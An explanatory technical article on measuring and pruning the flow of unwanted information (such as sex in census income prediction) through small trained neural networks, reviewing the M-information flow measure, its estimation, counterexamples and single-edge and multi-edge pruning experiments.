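# Editing trained neural networks to remove their dependence on unwanted information

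## How a trained network comes to depend on information it should not use

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a row of census answers, into an output, such as a label. A training procedure runs it on many examples with known labels and adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until its outputs mostly match those labels. The trained network may base its output on information its users do not want it to use, for example a person's sex when it estimates income, or the grass behind a cow when it names the animal. Editing removes or alters some parts of the network after training. The aim is to reduce the unwanted dependence while preserving the rest of the network's behaviour. There are many ways to choose which parts to edit, and comparing them takes some care.

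A network can be pictured as a graph in which each node computes something and each edge carries one node's output to another, multiplied by the edge's weight. In a simple network, each node is a single neuron, which adds up the signals it receives, applies a fixed function to the total and passes on the result, called its activation. In larger networks, a node may be an image filter, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text) or a whole block of layers. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) describes small classifiers this way and points out that all the edges leaving a neuron carry the same activation and differ only in their weights.

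### Skewed training data

Training favours any cue that lowers the error on the training examples, whether or not the cue has much to do with the task. If most of the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, a network can score well on "cow" by detecting grass. Networks trained on such pictures then fail on a cow at the beach, an example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Similarly, Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025), in *No Training Wheels*, mention hair-colour datasets with too many blond women, which turn sex into a cue for hair colour. A network that relies on this cue can do well on average and still fail consistently on people who break the pattern.

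Leaving the attribute out of the inputs does not help much. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) observe in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that other features can predict it, and call these features redundant encodings. A network that never receives a person's sex may still infer it fairly well from occupation and working hours.

Networks also tend to learn easy cues first. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained a classifier on coloured handwritten digits. It learned the colour rapidly at the start, and the digit itself became dominant only later. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a similar result for a two-layer network. Their label depends on whether two input bits differ, which the network can only learn by combining them.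 A third bit agrees with the label in most examples. The network learns the third bit first, and exponentially fast. If the examples where this bit disagrees with the label are rare enough, the network's accuracy on them tends to zero, even with enough data to learn the true rule if the cue were absent.

With more exceptions in the data, their simulated networks learned the rule but also kept the cue, in a separate group of neurons. That is encouraging for removing the cue while keeping the rule, though simulations with ten neurons are weak evidence about large networks. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) studies a more realistic case, pictures of birds on different backgrounds. Its networks do poorly when the bird and the background conflict, but they are accurate when the misleading background is absent, so they have learned the right feature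 and an edit can preserve it.

### Dependence in bits

Many of the studies measure dependence with two quantities from information theory. Entropy expresses, in bits, how uncertain a variable is. If a yes-or-no variable is "yes" with probability p, its entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that always lands heads has 0 bits, and one that lands heads a third of the time has about 0.918 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable lowers the entropy of another. Writing Z for the unwanted attribute and Y for the true label,

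I(Z; Y) = H(Z) − H(Z | Y),

where H(Z | Y) is the average entropy left in Z for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

Suppose a dataset contains 300 men and 300 women, and 200 of the men and 100 of the women have the label "high income". Venkatesh and colleagues built this skew into a sample of US census records. Before we know whether a person has the label, either sex is equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. Two thirds of the people with the label are men, and two thirds of those without it are women, so the entropy that remains once we know the label is H(1/3). Knowing the label therefore provides 1 − H(1/3) ≈ 0.082 bits of information about sex.

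A perfectly accurate predictor reproduces the label, so it inherits the label's dependence on the attribute and reveals the same 0.082 bits. A network may also add dependence of its own. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) define a network as biased if its output shares a different amount of information with the attribute than the true label does. They apply this definition to test data in which label and attribute are unrelated, so any dependence in the output comes from the network. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automated scoring of English learners, subtracts the disparity between groups in the data from the disparity in the model's predictions and calls the remainder bias amplification.

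A network can add dependence on an attribute even when its training labels are independent of that attribute. Venkatesh and colleagues trained networks on artificial data with such labels, in which two of the three input features were informative about the label for only one of the two groups. The networks' outputs were still biased. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) reports that amplification seems to occur mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than the class the network should predict.

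### Statistical parity and equalized odds

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires the output Ŷ to be independent of the attribute Z. For a yes-or-no output, both groups must receive "yes" at the same rate. Independence means that the mutual information I(Z; Ŷ) is zero, and Venkatesh and colleagues use I(Z; Ŷ) as their measure of bias.

Hardt and colleagues object to parity on two grounds. It permits a lender to accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups' true rates differ. They propose equalized odds instead, which a perfect predictor always satisfies. It requires predictions to be independent of group only among people with the same true label. For example, among people who really have high incomes, men and women must be equally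 likely to be predicted "high income", and the same must hold among people who don't.

Five imaginary predictors for the 600 people show how far these measures can disagree.

| Predictor | Men / women predicted "high income" | Accuracy | Bits about sex | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the true label | 67% / 33% | 100% | 0.082 | holds |
| Goes by sex alone | 100% / 0% | 67% | 1 | fails |
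| Guesses at random, at each sex's true rate | 67% / 33% | 56% | 0.082 | fails |
| Gives both sexes the same rate with the fewest errors | 50% / 50% | 83% | 0 | fails |
| Copies the label half the time, otherwise tosses a coin | 58% / 42% | 75% | 0.020 | holds |

A predictor that guesses positive at the true rate for each person's sex reveals exactly as much about sex as the labels do. Subtracting the labels' dependence on sex from the predictor's therefore gives zero, even though the predictor uses nothing except sex. The subtraction gives only the net change, so unwanted dependence can go undetected if the network loses legitimate dependence at the same time.

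No edit that removes all of the inherited dependence can exceed the 83% accuracy on the skewed labels. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that under statistical parity, the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference between their true rates. Here the difference is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so with groups of equal size the average error is at least 1/6. Removing added dependence need not reduce accuracy.

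### Information that is present and information that is used

Information about an attribute can also be present inside the network without affecting its output. For example, a small separate classifier may be able to guess a person's sex from a node's activation even if the output doesn't use that information. Venkatesh and colleagues, whose measure of presence (M-information flow) builds on mutual information, describe a node whose activation closely tracks the attribute but whose outgoing weights are all zero, so removing it changes nothing. They also construct a node that carries no information about the attribute but acts as a gate, controlling whether that information passes through another part of the network, so removing it can change the bias.

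In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and keeps a separate signal for each, to count simple shapes. They tested which signals affected its answer using activation patching, which meant running the network on two matched images and copying a signal from one run into the other. In the final layers, a simple classifier could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the signal for a patch containing a shape, but swapping that signal no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the count was much harder to read from such patches, yet swapping one patch's signal could change the answer from one to two. The experiment used a toy task, a single trained network and 20 pairs of images, but it is enough to show that a network can contain information without using it.

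The presence of the information matters when an edit is meant to protect privacy, while its use matters when the edit is meant to prevent biased decisions. *CutClean* (2026), a pruning method for protecting privacy, describes the usual measure of privacy risk as an attacker's accuracy in predicting the attribute from the network's internal signals.

### Four kinds of edit

Pruning permanently removes a node or an edge by setting its weights to zero. *Fairness Pruning* (2026), for instance, zeroes every weight into and out of each selected neuron. Soft-pruning shrinks the weights gradually instead.

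Ablation replaces a component's signal with zero or another fixed value while the network runs. The weights stay as they were, so anyone who has them can undo the edit. The rest of the network may also make up for the loss. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which later components partly compensated for ablated attention heads.

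Projection removes the part of a signal that lies along a chosen direction. If the signal is a list of numbers h and the direction is a unit vector u, the edited signal is h − (h · u)u, and the part perpendicular to u is unchanged. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, use an oblique (slanted) projection that exactly preserves the signal's covariance with the task label.

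Reweighting a component changes the strength of selected weights without deleting them. It is unrelated to the training technique of the same name, which gives some examples more influence than others.

People usually edit a network instead of retraining it because retraining a large model is expensive. De Moura Matos and colleagues add that rebalancing the training data is often impossible, because examples that break the unwanted pattern are scarce. Developers may also discover the bias only after training, or the rules may change. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) presents editing as a way to keep up with new legal and ethical requirements without retraining.

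Unlike these edits, retraining can teach the network a feature it never learned. In the extreme case that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed, removing the cue would leave the network almost nothing else to use. Venkatesh and colleagues expect methods that account for bias in the training objective to perform much better than their own pruning. They prune because those methods do not show which parts of an existing network to change, and because they eventually want to study brain circuits, which nobody can retrain from scratch. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that bias from early training persists through later fine-tuning, and conclude that repairs made after training may be fundamentally limited. They also argue that better data may not solve the problem. If a developer wants an image generator to show women in a profession at a certain rate, it is not enough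 for the training images to show them at that rate.

### Comparing one edit with another

Most edits can be made stronger, for example by pruning more nodes or shrinking the weights further. Measuring bias and accuracy at each strength gives a trade-off curve. One strategy is clearly better than another if its curve shows less bias at every level of accuracy. Often the curves cross, and then the choice depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. The choice also depends on how bias is measured. In the table, the equal-rates predictor is more accurate than the coin-tossing one and its predictions carry fewer bits of information about sex, but it does worse on equalized odds.

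The coin-tosser also shows why a falling curve is weak evidence by itself. The coin toss does not depend on sex, yet about three quarters of the bits about sex disappear, because noise in the output hides wanted and unwanted information alike. Careless damage to a network can have the same effect. A random control checks for this by applying the same edit to the same number of components chosen at random, preferably over several draws, since a single draw may be lucky. If the carefully chosen components give no better a curve than the random ones, the method of choosing them has contributed nothing.

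*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls for a control of this kind whenever an edit is meant to remove a cue but preserve performance on the task. It also describes an experiment that uses a classifier trained on balanced data as another comparison, which roughly indicates how much an edit could have achieved.

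## Measuring information flow in small classifiers and cutting every edge

The idea of measuring where unwanted information flows, and then cutting there, began with a question about how to treat the brain. Surgeons have started to implant electrodes in the brain's reward circuit to treat depression, addiction, obsessive-compulsive disorder and obesity. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that even a weak understanding of the circuit has been enough to motivate such operations. They cite an account in which addiction involves a strong bias towards immediate rewards. A doctor would like to correct that bias with the smallest possible change and leave the circuit's other functions alone.

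Trying every possible target in a patient is impractical because the number of possible interventions grows exponentially with the number of sites, and some interventions are irreversible. Recording a neural circuit's activity is much easier, so Venkatesh and colleagues asked whether recordings alone can show where to intervene. Simultaneous recordings from all the regions of one circuit are still rare, so they tested the idea on small artificial networks that had learned wanted and unwanted associations from the same data. In such a network, an experimenter can record every signal, cut any connection and see the effect immediately.

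Neuroscientists already had ways of measuring influence between brain regions. One of them, Granger causality, tests whether the past of one signal improves the prediction of another, regardless of what the signals are about. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019) describe a case in which it gives the wrong direction. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. Bob returns his current estimate over a clean line, Alice replies with the remaining error, and they repeat this until Bob's estimate is good. Bob's transmissions predict Alice's perfectly, while noise limits how well hers predict his. Granger causality is therefore greater from Bob to Alice, although the message travels from Alice to Bob. In their view, neuroscience lacked a definition of the flow of information about one chosen variable, which they call the message. In the experiments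 on bias, the message is either the unwanted attribute or the true label.

### Two signals that are informative only together

Measuring flow by the mutual information between a node's signal and the message misses some cases entirely. Let the message M be the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and let R be a second, independent toss. One node transmits R, and another transmits the exclusive-or M ⊕ R, which is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they agree. Whatever M is, M ⊕ R is 1 half the time, so it carries no information about M. Neither does R. But a node that receives both signals can recover M exactly, because M is 1 precisely when the two signals differ.

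Conditional mutual information captures this. It is the amount by which learning A lowers the uncertainty about M for someone who already knows B:

I(M; A | B) = H(M | B) − H(M | A, B).

Someone who knows only R is still completely uncertain about M, so H(M | R) is 1 bit. Learning M ⊕ R as well removes all of that uncertainty, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit, although the ordinary mutual information between M and M ⊕ R is zero. Information that appears only when signals are combined is called synergy. *Defining and Inferring Flows of Information in Neural Circuits* (2020), a short account of the theory, gives an example without coin tosses, in which one brain area carries M + Z and another carries Z, where Z is random noise. If the noise is large, the sum contains very little information about M, but subtracting Z recovers M exactly.

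It is less obvious which other signals an observer should already know. Venkatesh and colleagues (2019) settle this by requiring that if no signal at one stage of a computation carries information about the message, no signal at a later stage does either, since the information cannot vanish and come back. They test several definitions against this requirement. In each row of the table below, a later node can recover M from the signals listed. The entries show how many bits about M each signal alone carries under three candidate definitions (S is another independent coin toss).

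| Signals at one stage | On its own | Given the most helpful single other signal | Given all the other signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, M ⊕ R | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R, S, M ⊕ R ⊕ S | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R twice, M ⊕ R twice | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every column contains a zero, so each of these definitions fails to detect the message somewhere. Conditioning on all the other signals fails in the last row because each signal has a duplicate and adds no information once that duplicate is known. Under the definition that works, a signal carries flow if it is informative about the message given at least one subset of the other signals, which may be empty. Venkatesh and colleagues proved that this definition meets the requirement, and that whenever an output depends on the message, an unbroken path of edges with flow connects the input to that output.

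R therefore carries flow about M, although no node computed R from M. R and M ⊕ R are each a fair coin toss and relate to M in the same way, so no measure that uses only observation could tell them apart. This result is useful for choosing a target, because replacing R with zero leaves the receiving node with only M ⊕ R, and the message is lost.

### The flow of a node and of an edge

To rank targets for pruning, one needs an amount of flow as well as a yes or no. For a node V with activation X(V), Venkatesh and colleagues define the M-information flow as

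F_M(V) = max over V′ of I(M; X(V) | X(V′)),

where V′ runs through all subsets of the nodes in the same layer. Taking the unwanted attribute as the message gives the bias flow, and taking the true label gives the accuracy flow. At the output there is nothing left to condition on, so the bias flow there is just I(Z; Ŷ), their measure of bias.

The word "flow" can mislead because information can be copied, so it need not divide between branches as water does at a fork in a pipe. In the last row of the table, each of the four signals has a flow of 1 bit, although the whole message contains only 1 bit.

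Since all the edges that leave a neuron carry the same activation, Venkatesh and colleagues tell them apart by multiplying the node's flow by the size of the edge's weight:

F_M(E) = |w(E)| · F_M(V).

If a node has a flow of 0.2 bits and two outgoing edges with weights 0.5 and −3, the edges get 0.1 and 0.6. The second edge gets more because, for the same activation, a weight of larger magnitude has a greater influence on the receiving neuron. Venkatesh and colleagues call this version "admittedly heuristic", and it is partly arbitrary. Their neurons use the leaky ReLU function, which passes positive totals on unchanged and shrinks negative ones. Doubling everything that enters such a neuron doubles its activation. If we then halve its outgoing weights, the network's output and the node's flow stay the same, but the flow on each outgoing edge halves. Two networks with identical behaviour can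 therefore give different rankings of their edges.

The search over subsets takes a lot of computation because each neuron added to a layer doubles the number of subsets. A node in a layer of three has 4 subsets of companions, and a node in a layer of six has 32. For a pixel in a small, 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, the number is over 10^230, so Venkatesh and colleagues left out the input layer in their experiment on images.

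### From a classifier's accuracy to bits

Conditional mutual information is hard to estimate from data. Venkatesh and colleagues make it easier by using only yes-or-no attributes and labels, each split about evenly between its two values. They set aside half of the data for the analysis and train a separate support vector machine classifier to guess the attribute Z from the activation X of a node or group of nodes. Then they measure its accuracy a on examples it has not seen.

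Fano's inequality turns this accuracy into bits. Someone who knows X can run the classifier and obtain its guess. To find out Z, they would only need to be told whether the guess is wrong, and since it is wrong with probability 1 − a, that answer is worth at most H(1 − a) bits. The uncertainty left in Z can't be larger than this. A balanced yes-or-no variable starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, so

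I(Z; X) ≥ 1 − H(1 − a).

The last step uses the chain rule, according to which the information in two signals together equals the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds:

I(Z; X₁ | X₂) = I(Z; X₁, X₂) − I(Z; X₂).

Suppose a classifier predicts a person's sex with 85% accuracy from the node X₂. Then X₂ carries at least 1 − H(0.15) ≈ 0.390 bits. If a classifier that also uses X₁ reaches 90%, the pair carries at least 1 − H(0.10) ≈ 0.531 bits. The estimated contribution of X₁ is the difference, 0.141 bits.

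Both figures are lower bounds, but their difference is neither a lower nor an upper bound. If X₂ carries 0.5 bits and its classifier missed some of them, while the figure for the pair is right, then X₁ adds only 0.031 bits and the estimate is more than four times too high. If the classifier for the pair misses more information than the one for X₂, the estimate is too low. It can even be negative, because adding an input that contains only noise may lower a classifier's accuracy. Venkatesh and colleagues set such negative values to zero. The flow is the maximum of many such estimates, and taking the maximum also tends to select those that are too high.

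Even the best possible classifier can give a loose bound. For example, an activation that reveals sex with certainty for half of the people and reveals nothing about the others carries 0.5 bits. The best possible classifier is right about everyone in the first half and about half of the rest, so its accuracy is 75%, from which the formula gives only 0.189 bits. The estimator gives the same result for an activation that supports a 75% guess equally for everyone, which really does carry 0.189 bits.

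The procedure is also slow. A layer of three neurons has seven non-empty groups, and each group needs one classifier for the attribute and one for the label. Venkatesh and colleagues tune every classifier by cross-validation, fitting it hundreds of times. For 100 small networks trained on artificial data, the whole analysis took more than eleven hours on an eight-core desktop processor.

As a fast alternative, they treat the attribute and the activations as if they followed a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The mutual information then depends only on correlations. For a single activation whose correlation with the attribute is ρ,

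I(Z; X) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

The published appendix omits the minus sign from this formula, which would make the information negative. The general version for several activations, printed just below it, has the right sign. A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to 0.322 bits. The approximation is crude, since a correlation of 0.9 would give about 1.2 bits, more than any yes-or-no variable can contain. But it cuts computing time from hours to under two minutes, and although it overestimated the information on the census data, it led to much the same comparisons between pruning strategies.

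The Gaussian estimates failed on the artificial data. Two of its three features have roughly the same average in both groups but vary much more widely in one. This difference in spread is often enough to tell the groups apart, but it barely affects a correlation. The estimates became erratic, partly because the calculation inverts nearly singular matrices, which magnifies small errors. A linear support vector machine also did poorly, so Venkatesh and colleagues used a classifier with curved boundaries on the artificial data and a linear one on the census data. An estimate of flow therefore depends on whether the estimator can find the right kind of pattern, and a node may appear to carry no information because the estimator was too simple.

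### A large flow without an effect, and an effect without a flow

Even a perfect estimate of flow would not always predict the effect of a cut. In one of the two counterexamples from Venkatesh and colleagues, a node tracks the attribute but its outgoing weights are zero. The edge version of the measure handles this case correctly, because multiplying by zero gives a flow of zero. But if the node feeds a second neuron through a large weight, and that neuron's outgoing weights are zero, the edge between them has a large flow even though cutting it does not change the network's output.

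The other counterexample was the node that acts as a gate. Suppose one node carries M, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the gating node beside it carries an independent signal W, which is 0 or −2 with equal probability. (The paper uses more general values.) A neuron in the next layer adds the two and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. When W is 0, the output equals M. When W is −2, the total is never positive, so the output is always 0. The output therefore carries about 0.31 bits about M. The gating node has no flow about M, either by itself or in combination with its neighbour. But if we prune it, W is always 0 and the output carries the full 1 bit about M, so pruning it more than triples the bias.

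These cases reflect a general result from causal inference, which Venkatesh and colleagues cite. Observing how variables vary together does not generally determine what will happen if someone changes one of them. The 2019 paper gives the example of two nodes that send identical signals to a third, which may use both signals or only one. Every recording would look the same in either case, but cutting one connection might destroy the output or do nothing, and only an intervention can reveal which.

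The problem is easier in an artificial network than in a brain, because the weights are known as well as the signals. However, the edge version of the measure uses only one of these weights, the one on the edge itself, and does not account for what happens further downstream. Whether flow predicts the effect of pruning in trained networks therefore has to be tested by experiment.

### Pruning each edge alone

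Venkatesh and colleagues tested this directly. In each of four settings, they trained 100 networks on the same data with different random starting weights. They then removed one edge at a time, keeping all the others intact, and recorded how the accuracy and the bias changed. They express bias here as a percentage. For the images, they describe it as how accurately a classifier can guess the attribute from the network's output, so 50% means no bias.

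The smallest networks have three inputs, one hidden layer of three neurons and two output units, which makes 15 edges. Venkatesh and colleagues trained them on the artificial data and on a sample of US census records in which the unwanted attribute is sex. A somewhat larger network for the census data has five inputs and two hidden layers. The deepest network, with five hidden layers of six neurons each, sorts images of four handwritten digits into two classes, and the unwanted attribute is whether the digit is odd or even.

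The table gives the correlation between an edge's flow and the change that followed when Venkatesh and colleagues removed that edge. A negative correlation is the hoped-for result, because it means that removing edges with more flow led to larger drops. The layers run from input to output. For the digits, layer 1 consists of the edges that leave the first hidden layer.

| Setting | Flow and outcome | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
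|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, small network | Bias | −0.47 | −0.03 | | | |
| | Accuracy | −0.35 | −0.20 | | | |
| Census, small network | Bias | −0.52 | −0.18 | | | |
| | Accuracy | −0.77 | −0.11 | | | |
| Census, larger network | Bias | −0.62 | −0.48 | −0.10 | | |
| | Accuracy | −0.57 | −0.51 | −0.04 | | |
| Digits, deep network | Bias | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.12 |
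| | Accuracy | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.11 | −0.02 | +0.03 |

In the three settings with small networks, flow predicts the effect of pruning an edge moderately well, except in the last layer. The strongest correlation for bias is −0.62, so a linear fit accounts for about 38% of the variation in how much the bias changed. For the small network trained on artificial data, the figure is 22%. Most of the variation is therefore unexplained, and pruning only the edge with the largest bias flow could easily reduce bias less than expected.

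The weak result for the last layer is probably due to redundant edges. These networks have one output unit for "yes" and one for "no", and the unit with the larger value decides the answer. Suppose a hidden neuron raises the "yes" unit by 2 and lowers the "no" unit by 2, which shifts the difference between them by 4. If we cut one of its two edges, the neuron still shifts the difference by 2 in the same direction, so many of the answers will stay the same. An edge in this layer can therefore have a large flow and matter little, because the neuron's other edge carries the same information to the other unit. Venkatesh and colleagues offer this explanation, but they did not repeat the test with a single output unit, which would have been a simple way to check it.

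Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that information flow can suggest targets for interventions. The correlations support this for the earlier layers of very small networks, but are less convincing as evidence that bias flow identifies the edges responsible for bias in particular. An edge with a large weight tends to matter more whatever information it carries, and the weight is a factor in the edge's flow. Venkatesh and colleagues report no comparison with the weight alone, so we don't know how much the information adds. They also don't report whether bias flow predicts changes in bias better than accuracy flow does.

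The two flows also overlap in the census data. The 2019 paper warns that the flows of two messages may be hard to separate if the messages depend on each other. Income and sex share 0.082 bits of information in the census sample, so a neuron that carried only a person's true income would still have some bias flow. The artificial data avoid this problem because their labels are independent of the attribute.

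The correlations also call for caution because each one pools the edges of 100 networks. A network that relies heavily on the attribute is likely to have larger bias flows throughout and more bias to lose. Some of the correlation might therefore reflect differences between networks rather than differences between the edges within a network, which are what someone editing it needs to know about. Edges from the same network are also not independent observations, so the very small p-values in the appendix (about 10⁻¹⁶⁰ for the correlation of −0.62) probably overstate the certainty. Experiments that prune many components at once, ranked by the ratio between the flows, give better evidence that the two flows point to different edges.

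For networks of this size, skipping the measurement and trying all 15 cuts would be much easier. The result matters mainly for systems such as a brain, where a cut is harmful or irreversible, and perhaps for networks with too many combinations of edges to test.

### Why the pattern fades in the deeper network

The correlations almost disappear in the digit network, and the correlation for bias in the last layer has the wrong sign. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that no single edge is likely to have much impact in such a large network. It has 156 edges after the first hidden layer, and many of them may serve similar functions.

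An earlier study by Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, supports this explanation. They ranked neurons by the mutual information between each neuron's activation and the class of the image, then set more and more neurons to zero in order of rank and measured the errors along the way. They argue that most networks have far more neurons than they need, so removing just one often has a negligible effect and reveals little about its importance. Ablating several neurons together often does more damage than the sum of their individual effects.

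Redundancy is a particular problem for M-information flow because its definition takes a maximum over subsets of neurons to condition on. If two neurons carry identical signals, each gets the full flow, since the empty subset is always among the options. Pruning either one may do nothing, because the other still carries the signal. Conditioning on all the other neurons would give both a flow of zero, which correctly predicts the effect of removing one of them but not of removing both. Taking the maximum ensures that every carrier of the message is detected, but it often overestimates the effect of a single cut.

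In *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, Hintze and Adami (2023) instead measure "relay information", which counts only what a group of hidden neurons shares with both the input and the output, given the state of the remaining neurons. This addresses the dead-end counterexample, because information that never reaches the output does not count. To avoid testing every subset, they start with the full hidden layer and repeatedly drop the neuron whose removal loses the least information. For 20 hidden neurons, this takes about 200 tests, compared with about a million for every subset.

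They first checked the method on a network they had assembled from ten separate parts, each with two hidden neurons and trained to recognise a single digit, so that they knew which neurons recognised which digit. Relay information identified the right neurons. It also correlated with the effect of disabling neurons, though more weakly in a network trained in the ordinary way, where information about each digit spreads over many neurons. Redundancy is a problem here too. If three neurons relay some information and two others relay the same information, the search can drop any one of the five without losing any of it, and chance determines which group survives.

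The census and digit experiments differed in more than network size. For the digits, Venkatesh and colleagues used the fast Gaussian estimate, which had failed on the artificial data, so some of the fading may come from poor estimates of flow. The bias also differed. The digit network is about 98% accurate, and a classifier can correctly guess from its output whether the digit is odd or even about 65% of the time, close to the two thirds that the skewed labels alone would allow. The network adds hardly any dependence of its own, so a neuron may carry plenty of information about odd and even digits that never affects the answer. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

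Amjad and colleagues found another limit when they compared neurons across layers. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on images of digits and clothes, and a deeper network on colour photographs, with dozens of random starts for each. Within a layer, the more informative neurons tended to matter more for accuracy, at least with the ReLU function, which replaces negative totals with zero. But when they ranked neurons across all layers of the digit networks, removing the least informative first did more damage than removing neurons at random. Individual neurons in later layers generally carry more information about the class, so this ranking puts the early neurons at the bottom, even though everything later depends on them. They conclude that one should not compare these quantities between layers.

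In the single-edge tests, cutting a last-layer edge in a small network had less effect than cutting a first-layer edge with the same flow. Ranking all edges together by flow will therefore lead to some cuts that have little effect.

The measure's inventors have continued to work on it. Mehta and Grover (2022), in *Efficient interventions in a neural circuit from observations*, returned to the choice of targets. Mahon and Venkatesh (2023), in *Information Flows Reveal Computational Mechanisms of RNNs in Contextual Decision-making*, studied a recurrent network, in which signals loop back and the same units act at every time step. The network had to respond to different features of a stimulus depending on the context, a task already used in neuroscience. They report that they could use M-information flow to identify specialisation in individual units and to predict how interventions changed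 the network's decisions. This extends the measure to a network that more closely resembles a brain, but the test was again by one of the measure's inventors.

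## Pruning nodes, edges or paths in the same small classifiers

Removing one edge shows how much that edge matters, but reducing a network's bias usually takes several cuts, and some cuts reduce accuracy more than others. In the second half of their study, Venkatesh and colleagues compare strategies for choosing what to cut. These strategies use both flows, because the best component to cut has a lot of bias flow and little accuracy flow.

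### Three datasets with different sources of bias

| Data | Label | Unwanted attribute | Main source of bias | Hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Yes or no | Group 0 or 1 | Features that work for one group only | One of 3 neurons |
| Census | High or low income | Sex | Skewed labels | One of 3 neurons, or two of 3 |
| Digits | "4 or 9" or "5 or 8" | Odd or even | Skewed labels | Five of 6 neurons |

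In the artificial data, two hidden quantities U₁ and U₂ determine the label, with some randomness near the boundary between "yes" and "no". The network doesn't receive these quantities. It receives three features, in which Z is the person's group:

X₁ = 0.7 · Z · U₁ + noise

X₂ = 0.5 · Z · U₁ + noise

X₃ = 0.1 · U₂ + noise

The first two features measure U₁ fairly clearly for group 1 but contain only noise for group 0. X₃ is equally informative about both groups, but its signal is weak. If the noise has a variance of 0.04, as the notation in the paper suggests, the correlation between X₃ and U₂ is only 0.45.

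Venkatesh and colleagues kept 2,500 examples of each combination of label and group, so the label is independent of the group, but the trained networks are still biased. This is probably because X₁ and X₂ are close to zero for everyone in group 0, so most of that group gets whichever answer the network happens to give for values near zero.

They first tried to balance the census data in the same way, but networks trained on the balanced records had very little bias. They therefore selected 10,600 of the 48,842 records so that two thirds of the men and one third of the women had high incomes, so most of the bias in the census networks comes from the labels. The smaller network receives age, education and weekly working hours, and the larger one also receives numerical codes for occupation and type of employer.

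For the digits, they paired numerals that look alike, 4 with 9 and 5 with 8, and included twice as many 9s as 4s and twice as many 8s as 5s. Since 9 is odd and 8 is even, correctly identifying the pair also gives some information about whether the digit is odd or even.

### Choosing what to cut and how far

Pruning requires choosing whether to cut nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output, how to rank them, how many to cut, and how far to shrink their weights.

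Cutting a node means shrinking all of its outgoing weights. Venkatesh and colleagues rank nodes by the ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow:

score(V) = F_Z(V) / F_Y(V).

For an edge, they use the same ratio and multiply it by the size of the weight:

score(E) = |w(E)| · F_Z(E) / F_Y(E).

Each of the two edge flows contains |w(E)|, which cancels in the ratio, so without the extra factor all the edges leaving a node would have the same score. With it, an edge's score is the absolute value of its weight times the score of the node it leaves.

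A path is only as good a target as its lowest-scoring edge:

P* = the path P with the largest value of min score(E), over the edges E in P.

Each path takes the score of its lowest-scoring edge, so a path with edge scores of 0.9 and 0.8 is pruned before one with scores of 3.0 and 0.2. The aim is to find a route by which a lot of unwanted information could reach the output, and to shrink every edge along it. The small networks have 18 such paths and the larger census network has 90.

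Venkatesh and colleagues soft-prune the top few components by multiplying their weights by a factor that falls gradually from 1 to 0, measuring bias and accuracy along the way. This gives one trade-off curve for each combination of component type, ranking and number of components pruned. They did not test removing components one after another, but with two components they expect the curve to follow the one for the first component and then continue to the point where both are gone.

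A ratio ignores how large the flows are. A node with 0.004 bits of bias flow and 0.001 bits of accuracy flow scores 4, so the method prunes it before a node with 0.2 and 0.1 bits, which scores 2, even though removing the first node may have almost no effect. Small flows are also the hardest to estimate, and an error of 0.001 bits in the denominator could halve the first node's score or make it infinite.

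### When the node rule and the edge rule disagree

Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons, A and B, each with one edge to the "yes" unit and one to the "no" unit. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Neuron | Bias flow | Accuracy flow | Node score | Outgoing weights | Edge scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.3 and −0.4 | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 1.5 and −0.2 | 1.5 and 0.2 |

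If we can cut one node, the node rule selects A and shrinks both of its edges. If we can cut two edges, the edge rule first selects B's heavy edge, although B carries as much wanted information as unwanted. It then selects A's edge with weight −0.4. A's signal, which is more biased than B's, still reaches the output through A's other edge.

The edge rule also depends on scale because the weighted flow does. If we divide everything that enters A by 4 and multiply A's outgoing weights by 4, the network behaves as before, but A's edge scores become 2.4 and 3.2, so the edge rule now cuts both of A's edges. The node rule chooses A in either case.

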